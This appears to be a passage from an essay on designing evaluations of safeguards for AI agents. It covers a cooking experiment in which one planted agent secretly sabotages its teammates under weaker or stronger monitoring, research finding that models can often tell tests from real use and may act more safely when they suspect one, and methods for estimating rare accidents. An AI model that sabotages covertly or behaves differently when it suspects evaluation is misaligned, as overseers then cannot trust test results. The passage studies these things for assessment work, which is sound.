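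Repeating the same questions makes an average score more precise, but only up to a limit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) considers a case where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but even unlimited repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds. Adding questions has no such limit. On a real reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he accounted for the grouping of questions by passage.

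Grouping doesn't always matter this much. *OpenGameEval* (2026) built 84 tasks on 11 shared game settings and found almost no correlation between tasks in the same setting. An assessor should therefore measure the correlation in a pilot.

Using the same scenarios in every arm largely cancels out differences in difficulty. But a practice may help a lot in one scenario and not at all in another, and the only way to learn how typical its benefit is is to test more scenarios. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) paired its comparisons and ran 36 tasks 13 times each, yet concluded that adding tasks rather than repeats would have raised its statistical power.

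### The kitchen experiment as a model

The soup-making experiment by Heo and colleagues is a good model because it measured how much monitoring harms a healthy team as well as how much it helps a troubled one. They combined three kitchen layouts, four team conditions and two strengths of monitoring instruction, and ran each of the 24 combinations 30 times, for 720 episodes. In three of the conditions, one of the four agents secretly misbehaved in about 30% of the relevant steps. All conditions used the same random seeds, so the researchers could compare matched episodes.

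They asked separately whether teams noticed the saboteur, whether they recovered, and whether stronger monitoring hurt teams that had no saboteur.

| Saboteur | Episodes with a message that named it and described the problem | Soups, weaker monitoring | Soups, stronger monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Agrees to one job and does another | 61% | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Takes over teammates' jobs | 54% | 5.0 | 6.5 |
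| Leaves ingredients in inconvenient places | 31% | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Teams named the saboteur in at least 88% of episodes, whatever its type, so a test that measured only the detection rate would have found little difference between the types, even though the harm they did differed greatly. Saboteurs that misplaced ingredients did the most damage, and teams took longest to notice them, about 77 actions into an episode. This pattern held with all five models tested, from three companies.

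The benefit of stronger monitoring is less certain than the table suggests. An appendix gives different averages for what appear to be the same weaker-monitoring conditions, including 7.4 soups with no saboteur and 4.7 with misplaced ingredients. On those figures, stronger monitoring raised the average by at most half a soup for any type of sabotage, and still lowered it by more than two soups for teams without a saboteur.

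The experiment also used only three kitchens and one version of each kind of misbehavior, so its many repeats provide little evidence about other saboteurs. It compared weaker with stronger monitoring but had no arm without monitoring instructions. An assessor of the payment service should add that arm and a single-agent baseline, and test more scenarios with fewer repeats of each.

### Agents that recognize a test

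Models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify records of tests and of real work. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's models, the newest did best. These results measure how well models can identify tests when asked, not how often they consider whether they are being tested while working.

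Checking an agent's output for remarks about being tested isn't enough to tell whether it has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open-weight models differed between test questions and ordinary chat. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no hint that it had recognized the test, and this internal difference barely predicted which answers contained such a hint.

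Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *SayDo* (2026), models controlled simulated robots in hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% of the others. This link may not be causal, since an obviously dangerous task might prompt both suspicion and caution. Experiments that add or remove remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning have had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which this changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had little effect on open-weight models' answers.

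A useful practice could look worthless if agents that suspect an assessment follow it even when it isn't required. Suppose that requiring a combined test of recent changes cuts misses from 20% to 10% in live work. If agents run the test anyway during the removal experiment, the miss rate will be 10% in both arms, and the assessor may tell the builder to drop the requirement.

To make agents less likely to recognize a test, the assessor can build scenarios from copies of real requests and logs. She can then ask a model to tell the test records from live ones. Both sets of records should come from the same organization, because *EvalDetectBench* found that a model's judgment also depends on which model produced the record. She can also compare how carefully agents work in the two settings. If they run nine tests per change in the experiment and five in live work, she should treat her results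 as a best case.

### Anomalies nobody thought to insert

The people who designed the safeguards will tend to plant the kinds of faults they already had in mind. The assessor can ask an outsider to write some of the scenarios and withhold those from anyone who adjusts the agents. A program can also combine small faults at random, which will produce some combinations that no person would have thought of.

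Real near-misses show how much the test leaves out. If 8 of the service's last 20 near-misses matched no type planted in the test, the test didn't cover about 40% of what goes wrong, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 64%.

### Accidents too rare to count

If *n* independent runs produce no accidents, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), so ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 accident-free runs. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a rate far too low for such tests to establish. Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents also face an open-ended range of tasks, so even a huge number of accident-free runs supports a rate only for tasks like those tested.

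An assessor can estimate how often a rare accident will happen from the rates of the more common steps that lead to it. Suppose a coding agent writes a dangerous change in 2% of runs, the reviewer misses 5% of those, and the live monitoring misses 10% of what remains. If the reviewer and the monitoring fail independently, one run in 10,000 ends in an accident. If the monitoring misses everything the reviewer missed, the rate is one in 1,000. The assessor can start several hundred runs from the point where the reviewer has approved a dangerous change, and measure how often the monitoring catches it. This method covers only accidents whose steps somebody has foreseen.

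### What a normal accident theorist would still say

If the experiment finds that the practices halve the number of missed anomalies, a normal accident theorist could accept the result and still keep her view. This is because Perrow's claim is about unforeseen combinations of failures, and the assessor mostly planted failures that somebody had foreseen. She could add that the experiment left out the owner, who may respond to a good report by doubling the number of releases.

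A record without accidents can't refute the claim that one will happen eventually. But Perrow's theory also implies that good practices should help least where interactions are complex and coupling is tight, and an assessor can test that. She could build a version of the payment service for each cell of Perrow's chart. Removing the queue before each release would tighten the coupling, and making the agents share more settings and records would add complexity. A program would then introduce random combinations of small faults into each version, with and without the practices.

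The results would count against the theory if the practices reduced serious harm as much in the complex, tightly coupled version as in the others, the safeguards caused few accidents of their own, and both findings held as the organization grew. They would support the theory if the practices worked in every version except the complex, tightly coupled one. For example, the practices might cut the share of runs with serious harm from 20% to 10% in a loosely coupled version but leave it at 20% in the complex, tightly coupled one. Detecting that difference would take about 450 runs in each of four groups (each version with and without the practices), which an assessor could easily do. A theorist could still object that a program can combine only the faults someone gave it, so the result would be more convincing if the same pattern appeared in the service's real incidents.
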